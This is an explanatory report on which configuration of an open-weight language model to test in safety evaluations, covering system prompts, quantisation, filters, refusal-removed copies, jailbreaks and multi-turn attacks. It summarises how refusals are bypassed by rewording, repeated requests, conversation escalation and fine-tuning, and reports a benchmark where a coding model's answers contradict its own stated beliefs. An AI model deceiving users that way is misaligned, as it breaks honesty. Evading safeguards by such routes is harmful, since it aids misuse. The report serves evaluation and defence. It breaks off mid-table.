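# Which configuration to test when judging the safety of an open-weight model

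## Open-weight models and the settings an evaluator must choose

A large language model produces text by running its input through billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and nearly everything the model can do depends on them. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) likens them to knobs and dials in a machine. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, the company keeps the weights private, and customers use the model through an app or an API (an interface that lets other software send it requests).

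Evaluators test the safety of both kinds of model by sending harmful requests or dangerous technical problems and grading the replies. But an open-weight model has no single running product to test. The model may run behind a company's filters, on a private server with no filters, or as a retrained copy, and it can look safe in one of these settings and unsafe in another.

### What publishing the weights permits

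Open-weight models are more commonly called "open source", which is usually inaccurate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, most developers publish the weights without the training code or data, and some attach restrictive licences, as Meta does with Llama. The weights alone are enough to run and modify a model, so the missing code and data matter less for safety than they might seem to.

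Someone who has the model's files can run it on their own computers, without an account and without sending private data to anyone. They can also train it further, which is called fine-tuning. *Ordinary fine-tuning* has a legitimate purpose, such as adapting the model to a minority language or to medical note-taking. *Malicious fine-tuning* aims to remove the model's refusals, raise its dangerous capability, or both. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (August 2026) reported the UK AI Security Institute's estimate that the most capable open models trailed the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

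Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, explain why open-weight models are hard to manage. Users can switch off any safety tool that sits outside the model, and can alter the model itself. Copies spread quickly among many people and jurisdictions, and send no reports back to anyone. The paper contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model; outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. If evaluators had found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month when the paper was written, OpenAI could not have removed it from existing copies.

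Withdrawing a model still does some good. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that halting downloads slows the spread, and that a developer can make a bad model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. But a determined user can find a rehosted copy, and a patch reaches only the people who choose to install it. The developer also can't monitor how people use the model, because it has no logs to read. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, suggest watching for indirect signs, such as abuse of comparable hosted models, but concede that this does not fully make up for the missing logs.

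All this makes testing before release very important. Z.AI, the Chinese developer that wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, released GLM-5.3 in steps. It first let vetted security partners try the model in controlled settings, then offered wider access through an API. It published the weights last, after finishing its safety evaluations, so until then it could still have decided to withhold them.

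### The model and the protections around it

Developers usually build a chat model in two stages. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across trillions of fragments. This produces a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer or write more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. In the second stage, developers train the base model on conversations and on judgements of good and bad replies. The result is a *chat model*, which follows instructions but declines some of them.

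Casper and colleagues review evidence that most of a model's core knowledge comes from pretraining and is hard to remove afterwards. Refusal training therefore tends to leave that knowledge in place. This also makes the phrase "testing the model raw" ambiguous. It generally means testing the developer's released chat model, unmodified and without external filters, for which *weights as published* is a clearer name. But it could also mean testing the base model, which may have had no refusal training.

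A *model-level safeguard* is a protection that the developer trains into the weights. Refusal training is the familiar kind. Another is leaving hazardous material out of the pretraining data, which changes what the model knows rather than what it will say. Casper and colleagues interpret the research so far as suggesting that filtering out whole scientific domains can give lasting protection, but that filtering for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or refusal, does not. However, one implementation of domain filtering was ineffective when researchers applied it to gpt-oss.

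A *system-level safeguard* is a protection outside the model's weights, such as a filter that screens requests and replies or a team that watches accounts for abuse. Some developers publish filters for their open models, as Alibaba does with Qwen3Guard, but whoever runs the model decides whether to install them. The UK AI Security Institute still considers them worthwhile against accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse, and as components that other developers can build into their products.

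### What makes up a configuration

A *configuration* is everything the evaluator fixes before a test begins. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, covers most of the parts described below in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), though the guide deals mainly with capability tests.

| Part | What the evaluator chooses |
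|---|---|
| Version of the weights | Base model, chat model or altered copy; full precision or quantised (with the numbers rounded to save memory) |
| System prompt | The instructions that whoever runs the model places before the user's first message, if any |
| Chat template | The markers that separate one speaker's turn from the next |
| Sampling settings | How much chance enters the choice of each word; for reasoning models, also how much reasoning to allow |
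| Tools | Web search, code execution, access to documents |
| Filters | Which outside checks run on requests and replies, if any |

Some of these seemingly routine settings can affect an evaluation's results. Two companies hosting the same open-weight model may serve it with materially different capabilities, because one has quantised it more heavily or allows shorter inputs. A faulty chat template can degrade replies in ways that don't show up in an average score. The Network therefore advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and to investigate large discrepancies. Outputs can also vary from run to run, even with the temperature (the main setting for randomness) at zero.

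Tools can change the result more drastically. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment with a model whose training had left it without knowledge of biological threats. It could still answer questions about them effectively when the researchers included a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer in its input. A test without the document would have missed this ability.

Many developers recommend how to run their model. The *recommended setup* is the system prompt, settings and filters that the release documents advise. It may add only a paragraph of instructions to the published weights, or it may add a layer of filters.

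### One request in three setups

Suppose a user asks a chat model for step-by-step instructions for making a hazardous chemical, and suppose the model's weights are public.

On a hosted service with a full set of protections, the user first needs an account and may have to prove their identity. A filter screens the request before the model receives it. If the request passes, the service puts its own system prompt before it, and the model's refusal training makes a refusal likely. If the model answers anyway, another filter can block the reply. The company also keeps records and can close the accounts of users who keep trying. Each of these barriers can fail. Tse and colleagues point out that customers who fine-tune a hosted model through an API can sometimes override its safeguards.

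When a user downloads the weights as published and runs them privately, there is no account, no company filter and no record of the requests. The user can write any system prompt or leave it out. The only remaining barriers to misuse are the model's refusal training and any gaps in its knowledge. If the model refuses, the user can keep rewording the request without anyone noticing.

In an altered copy, the refusals are gone too. Such a copy is called a *refusal-removed model*, or "helpful-only" by some developers. Making one is cheap. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026) describes how researchers there and at the non-profit FAR.AI defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tried. The user asking about the chemical doesn't need that skill, because they can download a copy someone else has altered. Michigan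 Public found that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, listed more than 6,000 models altered by one popular method, against about 600 in 2024. The remaining obstacle inside such a model is the gaps in its knowledge, and a web search may fill some of them.

Tse and colleagues sort users into tiers, from ordinary users who leave the weights alone to well-resourced actors with the means of a developer's own team. They consider the interaction between tiers more important than any one tier, because a skilled team can strip the safeguards once and ordinary users can then download the result. An evaluator therefore can't assume that amateurs will use only the published weights.

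### Capability, propensity and safeguard strength

A model's *capability* is what it can do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines this roughly as what the model would usually succeed at if it tried, barring unfavourable conditions. Its *propensity* is what it tends to do. A model that can explain how to develop a bioweapon but refrains from doing so has the capability without the propensity. Developers of open-weight models make much the same distinction. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model from Meta, describes tests of dangerous knowledge and a separate test of whether the model contradicts what it has learned to be true.

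*Safeguard strength* is how hard it is to obtain what the model or the surrounding system withholds. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows one way to measure it. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Red team members, who play the attacker, try to get them answered, and the developer plots the time each member spends against the number of requests fulfilled. The developer then adjusts these curves for protections it has assessed separately, such as banning accounts. That adjustment doesn't apply to a privately run copy, because nobody can ban its user. If a user can find a copy with refusals removed, getting the requests answered may take little longer than downloading it.

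These quantities interfere with one another in a test. If a model refuses a chemistry question and the grader marks the refusal as a wrong answer, the capability score comes out too low. Other tendencies also distort scores. In experiments on traits such as risk aversion and introversion, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that differences in propensity led systems with similar capabilities to perform differently, in predictable ways. Evaluators address this through *elicitation*, which means trying to get the best performance a model is capable of, for example by rewriting prompts until it understands the task and stops refusing. The more successful the elicitation, the less the result reflects how the model behaves without it.

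A model's propensities also depend on its prompt as well as its weights. The method in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) relies on this, since evaluators use system prompts to push a model along a scale from −3 to +3 for each trait. A measured propensity therefore describes how the weights behave under a particular prompt.

The most common safety score is the *compliance rate*, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Suppose two models each face 100 requests for help with a chemical weapon. One answers 90 of them, but every answer is useless. The other answers only two, both correctly, but could answer all 100 correctly if it didn't refuse. The second model has a much lower compliance rate, but it is far more dangerous once someone removes its refusals. Its low rate also doesn't establish that its safeguards are strong. If the evaluator asked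 each question once, in plain words, the rate measures the model's tendency to refuse plain requests, and a red team might get past those refusals in ten minutes.

### Which configuration should carry the verdict

Whoever decides whether the model is safe enough to publish or use still has to base that decision on tests of some configuration. Tse and colleagues argue that evaluators can judge a closed model as its provider deploys it, with prompts, refusals and monitoring in place. For an open-weight model, they want evaluators to measure what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning, since the release gives such actors access along with everyone else.

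The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks that test conditions reflect, as far as is practical, how people will use the model, and most people who use an open-weight model are not trying to build a weapon with it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as requiring elicitation to match both the abilities of likely misusers and the expected context of use. For an open-weight model, these two requirements may call for testing different configurations, and perhaps lead to opposite verdicts on its safety.

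Developers' published tests have mostly omitted altered copies of their models. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 for five kinds of safety work: filtering the training data, training the model to resist tampering, testing it under tampering, releasing it in stages and tracing its copies. The developers of six families mentioned some data curation. Only gpt-oss's developer reported tests of deliberately altered versions, and none mentioned the other three kinds of work. Developers may have done work they didn't document, and the survey stops at October 2025. Still, a reader comparing those models at the time would have had to rely almost entirely on tests of unaltered weights.

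The right configuration to test may depend on the harm. A distressed teenager who gets bad advice from a companion app is using the configuration the app's maker set up, so evaluators would learn little about that risk from testing a maliciously fine-tuned copy. A group trying to make a pathogen has a strong reason to alter the model first, which makes the unaltered model's refusals a poor guide to the danger. For fraud, harassment, cyberattacks and many other harms, it is much less clear which version the person doing harm will use. Testing the most dangerous version also doesn't settle how much a release matters, since other models and tools may already provide some of what it offers.

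## Testing the weights as published

Two evaluators could both follow an instruction to test the weights as published, with no outside filters, and still test different things.

### What "raw" can mean

Testing a model "raw" sometimes means testing the base model. A compliance rate means little for a base model, because it may continue a harmful request as text instead of answering or refusing it. Testing a base model can show what it learned in pretraining, but someone who wants a chatbot would normally download the chat model.

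"Raw" can also mean the chat model with an empty system prompt. Whether the prompt is empty depends on the chat template, a short script that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. Developers usually publish the template with the weights, and it can contain a default system prompt that it inserts when the user hasn't written one. The template for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 chat models, for instance, inserts a line that gives the model's name and maker and describes it as a helpful assistant. An evaluator who leaves out the system prompt is then testing the model with that line, perhaps without knowing it. Another developer's default could contain safety instructions, which might make the model refuse more than it would with no prompt.

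The configuration a user runs depends on how they start the downloaded model. For Z.ai's GLM-5.2, Hugging Face offers ready-made code that loads the chat model and passes one user message through the packaged template. The code supplies no system prompt, so anyone who runs it unchanged gets the chat model plus whatever default the template contains. The same page has instructions for notebooks and local apps, and an app can add its own prompt or settings.

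"As published" most naturally means the chat model with the developer's template unchanged and no system prompt added. An evaluator can remove the remaining doubt by printing the exact text the model receives and publishing it with the results.

### How CAISI ran GLM-5.2

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, describes the configuration it used in some detail in an appendix to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The report, dated July 8, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it on June 16, 2026.

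CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It did not test the model through Z.ai's API or other hosting companies, and it warned that such tests might give different results, especially for safeguards.

CAISI also had to choose a precision. The unquantised version, FP16, uses 16 bits for each number in the model, while FP8 uses eight and needs about half the memory. CAISI ran FP8 because Z.ai seemed to be serving that version to its own users. It then reproduced Z.ai's published scores on a set of graduate-level science questions and a mathematics competition, to check that the rounding hadn't noticeably harmed the model and that nothing else was wrong with the setup.

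That is good evidence about capability but weaker evidence about refusals. Rounding could conceivably leave exam scores unchanged and still make the model comply with some borderline requests it would otherwise refuse, or refuse some it would otherwise answer. CAISI doesn't report refusal rates at both precisions, so its safeguard results strictly apply only to the FP8 version. Someone whose hardware is short of memory might run a copy with four bits per number, which differs even more from what CAISI tested.

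CAISI used the published weights with no filters, but followed Z.ai's recommendations for the remaining settings, which covered the length of inputs and outputs, the randomness of sampling, the amount of reasoning (set to the maximum) and the system prompt. So this was not quite the bare configuration described above. A few lines of prompt can measurably change a model's scores. On mathematics benchmarks, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without a custom prompt from Z.ai that told it how to lay out its answers.

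CAISI left the model-level safeguards active in every model and tested no copies with refusals removed. For the capability tests, it used versions of the closed American models (Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5) with system-level safeguards switched off, so that filters wouldn't lower the scores. For the safeguard tests, it used the public versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, including any domain-specific filters. GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese open-weight models had no filters in either set of tests, because a person hosting them privately would have none by default.

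### What CAISI found

Whether GLM-5.2 helped with hacking depended heavily on what CAISI asked. One test used 30 single-message requests. Each clearly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because many cyber tasks also have legitimate uses. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, even when CAISI applied the most effective of 30 publicly known *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. The jailbreak also tended to make the replies less detailed.

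In the other test, CAISI gave the model ten tasks from ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark. Each task supplies a vulnerable version of the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and the patch that fixes the flaw. The model has to build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI counted how many messages, up to 300, each model completed before it refused or a filter stopped it, and GLM-5.2 never refused.

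CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with cyberattacks when the request isn't openly malicious. If CAISI had run only the first test, the model would have looked fairly safe against cyber misuse. The choice of requests mattered as much here as the choice of configuration.

A model that is willing to attempt an exploit may not succeed. Across all 41 ExploitBench tasks, GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the available milestones, which range from crashing the software to running arbitrary code on it. Opus 4.8 reached 38.1% and Mythos Preview 57.2%.

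On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison, but much more often than the American ones, and its answers contained more relevant detail. The test did not check accuracy, so a detailed but wrong answer would count as a failure of the safeguards even though it might be useless to someone making a weapon. Z.ai had published no safeguard results of its own to compare with these.

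### Why these results are a lower bound

CAISI describes its safeguard results as a "lower bound" because they measure how easily someone can misuse the model through prompting alone. A downloader can send the same prompts and can also remove the model's refusals. If the published weights answer 10% of a set of harmful requests, a determined user can get at least 10% answered, and possibly all of them.

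The true figure may be close to the bound or far above it. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit tasks, so removing its refusals couldn't raise its compliance on them. It refused most of the openly malicious cyber requests, so its compliance on those could rise a lot. In biology, removing the refusals would produce more answers, but without a measure of accuracy it isn't clear how much more useful help they would contain.

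CAISI also didn't test everything that prompting can do. Its refusal tests for cyber used single messages and a fixed collection of jailbreaks, whereas a private user can keep rewriting a request. Sometimes repeating the same request is enough, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found while measuring the hacking ability of open-weight models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely interfered with the testing. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program operates from its compiled code), and AISI got past the refusals by trying the same tasks a few more times.

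If a model refuses a particular request 80% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that it refuses ten times in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A user who asks ten times therefore has about an 89% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, since a model may refuse some requests every time. Still, an evaluator who asks once and reports 20% compliance could greatly understate what a patient user would get.

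### Testing through a hosted service

Evaluators can't always run the weights themselves. The weights may not be public yet, or the model may be too large for their hardware. They can send their questions to a hosted version instead, but the host chooses the precision, template, system prompt and filters, and may change any of them without telling the evaluator.

AISI and CAISI were in this position with Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched on July 16, 2026. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by July 27, and the agencies released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23. They do not name the host, but explain that they ran only a selection of cyber tests because of the hosting setup. As in the GLM-5.2 assessment, they tested the American closed models with system-level safeguards off.

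Kimi K3 reached 32% of the milestones on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20. The agencies also had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of the ExploitBench tasks or the network attack.

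Testing a hosted model can show that the published weights will help with an attack, but it can't establish that they will refuse. If the hosted model attempts an attack, neither its refusal training nor the host's filters have stopped it, so someone running the same weights privately, with fewer protections, can expect at least as much help. If the hosted model refuses, the refusal may have come from the weights, a filter or the host's system prompt, and only the behaviour trained into the weights comes with the download.

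Capability results call for the same caution. If Kimi K3 completed the network attack while running on someone else's servers, the downloaded weights should be able to do it too, given the same tools and precision. Its failure to achieve code execution is less conclusive, since heavy quantisation or a restrictive setting at the host could have held it back. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 on the same basis as the other open-weight models it tests once the weights were out, which would help settle this. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that Moonshot has since published them.

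All this assumes that the host and the downloader have the same weights, which may not be true if the developer is still working on the model. During the staged release of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, Z.ai set aside two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls before publishing the weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A test run in the first week might have used a version of the model that was never published. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai's protections for GLM-5.3 included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the effects of that training are sure to reach someone who downloads the weights.

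The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks (those involving knowledge with both legitimate and harmful applications) and found that it refused none of them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports this result without specifying whether SaferAI used Z.ai's service or ran the weights itself. The difference matters little for this finding. If SaferAI used the service, any protections Z.ai had there failed to stop the model, and a private copy would presumably be no stricter. If it ran the weights, it tested the download directly. A report of 100% refusals would have been much harder to interpret without knowing the setup.

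SaferAI recorded no refusals from GLM-5.2, while CAISI saw it refuse most malicious cyber requests, most likely because the two organisations asked for different things. The requests it refused in CAISI's tests stated a malicious purpose, and CAISI also found no refusals on exploit development. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't complete the cyber benchmark on it. CAISI avoided this problem by switching off the closed models' filters for its capability tests.

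### Single messages and long conversations

Even with the configuration fixed, an evaluator has to decide whether to test the model with single messages or longer conversations. In a *single-turn* test, the evaluator sends one message and grades the reply. In a *multi-turn* test, the evaluator continues the conversation and adapts to the model's replies, for instance by starting with harmless questions and working towards the harmful one.

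In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) used both methods on eight open-weight models. They work at Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems. For the single-turn test, they sent each model 1,024 prompts drawn at random from a private collection. For the multi-turn test, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo pursue 96 malicious aims using five conversational strategies. This produced 499 conversations, averaging five to ten turns.

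| Model | Single-turn attacks that succeeded | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Google Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 25.9% |
| OpenAI gpt-oss-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| Meta Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |

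The average attack success rate rose from 13% in single messages to 64% in conversations. A company that accepts a model only if fewer than 20% of attacks succeed would accept seven of the eight models based on the single-message results, but none based on the conversation results.

The ranking also changes between the single-turn and multi-turn tests. Gemma moves from fifth to first, while Phi-4 drops from a tie for first to fourth. A buyer comparing models could therefore choose a different one depending on which test they looked at.

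Longer conversations may not have caused the whole increase, because the two tests also used different prompts and attack methods. GPT-3.5 Turbo also graded the conversations in which it was the attacker, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that model-based grading can produce false positives and false negatives. They describe the increase as two- to tenfold, but the rates in the table show a range from about 1.7-fold for Gemma to 8.5-fold for Phi-4.

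Chang and colleagues attribute Gemma's good result to Google's emphasis on safety, but the model's size could also explain it. This version of Gemma has only about a billion parameters, compared with 70 billion for the Llama model. A model that small may be worse at following a long, devious conversation to its harmful end.

Chang and colleagues also used a mix of API endpoints and local copies without saying which they used for each model, so a host's filter or system prompt could have affected some of the figures. Their results give strong reason to include conversations in a test of published weights, but are weaker evidence for ranking these eight models.

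The openly malicious cyber requests in CAISI's assessment may therefore have made GLM-5.2 look more resistant than it would be to a persistent questioner. The size of that effect is unknown because Chang and colleagues tested an earlier, smaller GLM model on a much broader mix of harms.

### The case for this baseline

The best argument for testing the weights as published is that everyone can test the same model. Unlike a hosted service, which may change suddenly, a downloaded file stays the same. An evaluator who doubts a result can obtain the identical weights and repeat the test, even years later and without the developer's cooperation.

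Evaluators can get different scores from the same weights. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's evaluation and 24% in the joint assessment later in July. CAISI notes that its results on a popular software engineering benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in system prompts, token budgets and scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). Outsiders can't fully repeat CAISI's safeguard tests because the questions are private, so the weights are the only part of those tests that anyone can reproduce exactly. Keeping the questions private is sensible, because publishing them would circulate harmful requests and let developers train on the test.

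Supporters can also argue that the baseline makes models comparable, since no model benefits from a filter that another lacks. This works reasonably well among open-weight models, though the evaluator must still choose between giving every model the same settings and using the settings each developer recommends, as CAISI did. Even if the evaluator omits the system prompt for every model, one model's template may insert a default prompt while another's inserts nothing.

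Developers also differ in how much of the safety work they leave to others. Chang and colleagues point out that Meta expects companies building on Llama to tailor its safety to their product, and that Mistral acknowledges Large 2 has no moderation mechanisms. A poor score for either model accurately describes the downloaded model, but is less informative about a product whose maker has added the missing protections. Comparing a bare open-weight model with a closed one that has all its filters may also be unfair.

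The weakest of the three arguments is that this baseline represents the unskilled user, who can download a model but doesn't know how to alter it. But such a user may not be able to run the largest models. TechInformed gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At eight bits each, they would fill about 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. CAISI needed data-centre chips to run GLM-5.2. Most amateurs who use models of this size will probably do so through a hosted service, with its prompt and filters. Those who run a model at home will tend to choose a smaller one or a heavily quantised copy.

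Sending a single plain request to the published weights does not realistically simulate even an unskilled attacker, who can download a copy with the refusals removed. The attacker may not even need one. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that very basic rewording, such as claiming a defensive purpose, got past GLM-5.2's refusals. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed the successor model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so they have an interest in the comparison with Anthropic's own models, against which the same attacks failed. But their result fits what CAISI and AISI found with other open-weight models.

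The baseline is a much better match for people who run an unmodified model for ordinary purposes and want it to behave well. One danger they face is *agent hijacking*, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads while working for its user. CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks of this kind on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American closed ones. The attacker can't change the weights and the user doesn't want to make the model easier to hijack, so unless the user adds extra protections, the attacker has to defeat the model as published.

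## Testing with the developer's recommended prompt, settings and filters

Evaluators often follow at least some of a developer's advice on how to run a model, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. But "the recommended setup" can refer to advice that helps the model perform as well as possible or to advice that makes it safer, usually by adding a cautious system prompt or an outside filter. A test that follows only the performance advice may show how capable the model is while leaving out protections that its developer expects people to use.

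### Advice on performance and advice on safety

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) contains both kinds. The performance advice is specific. OpenAI trained the models on its own chat template, harmony, and considers using it correctly critical to their best performance. In a long conversation, for example, the software should delete the model's reasoning from earlier turns. Users set the amount of reasoning to low, medium or high with a keyword in the system prompt. On the 2025 AIME, a US mathematics competition, gpt-oss-120b scored 50.4% at the low setting and 92.5% at the high one, without tools. An evaluator who overlooked that keyword could badly underestimate the model.

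Developers have sometimes recommended a safety prompt. When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, its sample code began each conversation with instructions to be helpful, respectful and honest and to avoid harmful content. Meta soon stopped making this prompt the default because it led the model to refuse harmless requests. That December, Meta released Llama Guard, a separate model that classifies requests and replies as safe or unsafe.

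The two kinds of advice overlap, because a setting that seems to affect only performance can also change how safely a model behaves. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning can answer with or without reasoning first. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) gives results for both modes on FORTRESS, Scale's collection of 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless ones that resemble them. The model's risk score, where lower is better, was 56.4 with reasoning off and 25.8 with it on. Scale, which sells safety training, then trained the model further and cut the scores to 38.1 and 15.3. Turning on reasoning lowered the original model's score by more than the extra training did in either mode.

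Reasoning takes time and computing power, so a company might turn it off to save money. The model could then be much less safe than it was in published tests, even though the company hadn't changed anything labelled a safeguard.

### How Meta tested Code World Model

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (May 2026) compares Code World Model (CWM), a coding model with 32 billion parameters, with three other open-weight models. Meta tested each model with settings that the model's developer had recommended or had used in its own capability tests.

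| Model | System prompt | Temperature | Top-p | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | None | 0 (1.0 for hacking tasks) | 1.0 | None |
| Qwen3-Coder | None | 0.7 | 0.8 | Top-k 20, repetition penalty 1.05 |
| gpt-oss-120b | None | 1.0 | 1.0 | High reasoning |
| CWM | Be a helpful assistant and reason before responding | 1.0 | 0.95 | None |

Top-p and top-k limit the model to its more likely choices for the next word, and the repetition penalty makes it less likely to repeat itself. Meta set the output limit for all four models at 65,536 tokens (fragments of words), the highest that any of the developers had used, so that none would run out of room to reason. It also ran common benchmarks on the three comparison models to check that its setup hadn't weakened them.

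"None" presumably means that Meta added nothing to gpt-oss-120b's system prompt beyond what the template inserts. The prompt probably wasn't empty, because the model's reasoning level is set there.

Meta then departed from these settings where it expected other settings to improve the models' performance. In the hacking tests, each model had ten attempts at a task and passed if at least one succeeded. At a temperature of zero, Llama would have made nearly the same attempt ten times, so Meta raised the temperature to 1.0. It also replaced the default system prompts with ones that explained how to use a command line and run Python code. One of the new prompts also described the model as a skilled security professional and a top player in hacking competitions.

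Meta tried six system prompts on a selection of text-only, multiple-choice biology questions. The table shows CWM's scores on tests of molecular biology, virology, work with human pathogens and finding errors in laboratory protocols.

| System prompt | Molecular biology | Virology | Human pathogens | Protocols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's default | 28.9% | 21.8% | 29.4% | 49.5% |
| None | 32.3% | 24.0% | 31.4% | 53.1% |
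| "Take a deep breath" and work step by step | 31.3% | 24.0% | 34.0% | 52.5% |
| Best of three longer prompts giving the model an expert role | 31.9% | 22.3% | 31.3% | 52.6% |

CWM scored worse with its default prompt than with no prompt on all four tests. Using no prompt gave the best score, or tied for it, on three of them, so Meta used no prompt in its text-only biology and chemistry tests. If Meta had used the default prompt throughout, it would have slightly underestimated what the model can do for a user who deletes that one-paragraph prompt.

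The differences are small enough that chance could explain some of them. Meta puts the uncertainty on its final scores for the first three tests at about six to eight points in either direction. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores also tends to exaggerate performance a little, but for a decision about dangerous capability, a slight overestimate is safer than an underestimate.

Even with this effort, CWM did not do especially well. It solved 10 of 40 challenges on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, while the other models solved between 7 and 11. None of the models fully compromised any of the ten practice machines from the training site Hack The Box. On the biology and chemistry tests, CWM generally scored the same as the other models or lower. Meta concluded that CWM posed a "moderate" risk and that publishing it would add little to the risk from models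 already available.

Meta's settings left each model's refusal training in place, which may have affected the comparison. gpt-oss-120b refused 3–4% of the questions in one of Meta's biology tests. It solved the most Cybench tasks overall but failed all of the hardest ones. Meta noticed that it sometimes described a strategy in general terms without carrying it out, and suggests that these "soft refusals" may have contributed to the failures. Understating gpt-oss's ability would make CWM look more dangerous by comparison, so this wouldn't have biased Meta towards publishing, although understating CWM's own ability would have.

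Meta did not try malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that anyone misusing CWM would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is fairly plausible for training new dangerous skills into a model, which takes suitable data and some expertise. It is much less plausible for removing refusals, because an amateur can download a copy from which someone else has already removed them. Meta's own references include a 2024 paper by Dmitrii Volkov on removing Llama 3's safety training in minutes.

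Not testing a copy of CWM with refusals removed probably made little difference to the multiple-choice results, since CWM refused almost none of the questions. The omission matters more for the hacking tasks, where a model can hold back without openly refusing. Meta acknowledges that a fuller test would include malicious fine-tuning and plans to add it to future assessments.

### An honesty score that depended on the prompt

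Meta also tested CWM's honesty, this time with the default prompt, assuming that people would use that prompt in deployment. It used MASK, a benchmark that establishes what a model believes about a fact and, in 1,000 scenarios, pressures it with instructions that conflict with that belief. Meta counted a reply as honest if the model stuck to its belief or avoided the question. The *normalized* score includes only cases where the evaluator could establish what the model believed.

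CWM's normalized honesty was 55.5% when the grader could read both its reasoning and its answer, and 44.8% when the grader saw only the answer. The model's real belief often appeared in its reasoning, but the final answer was misleading. An app that hides the reasoning would therefore be a less honest product, even with the same weights and prompt.

Meta then changed the system prompt to have CWM describe the request, check whether fulfilling it would contradict its knowledge, discuss any conflict and explain its decision before answering. Normalized honesty rose by 13.4 percentage points with the reasoning visible and by 12.1 points without it.

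Most of the improvement came from more honest answers, not from more evasion. Meta looked closely at 387 scenarios in which it knew what the model believed:

| Type of answer | Default prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 92 | 147 |
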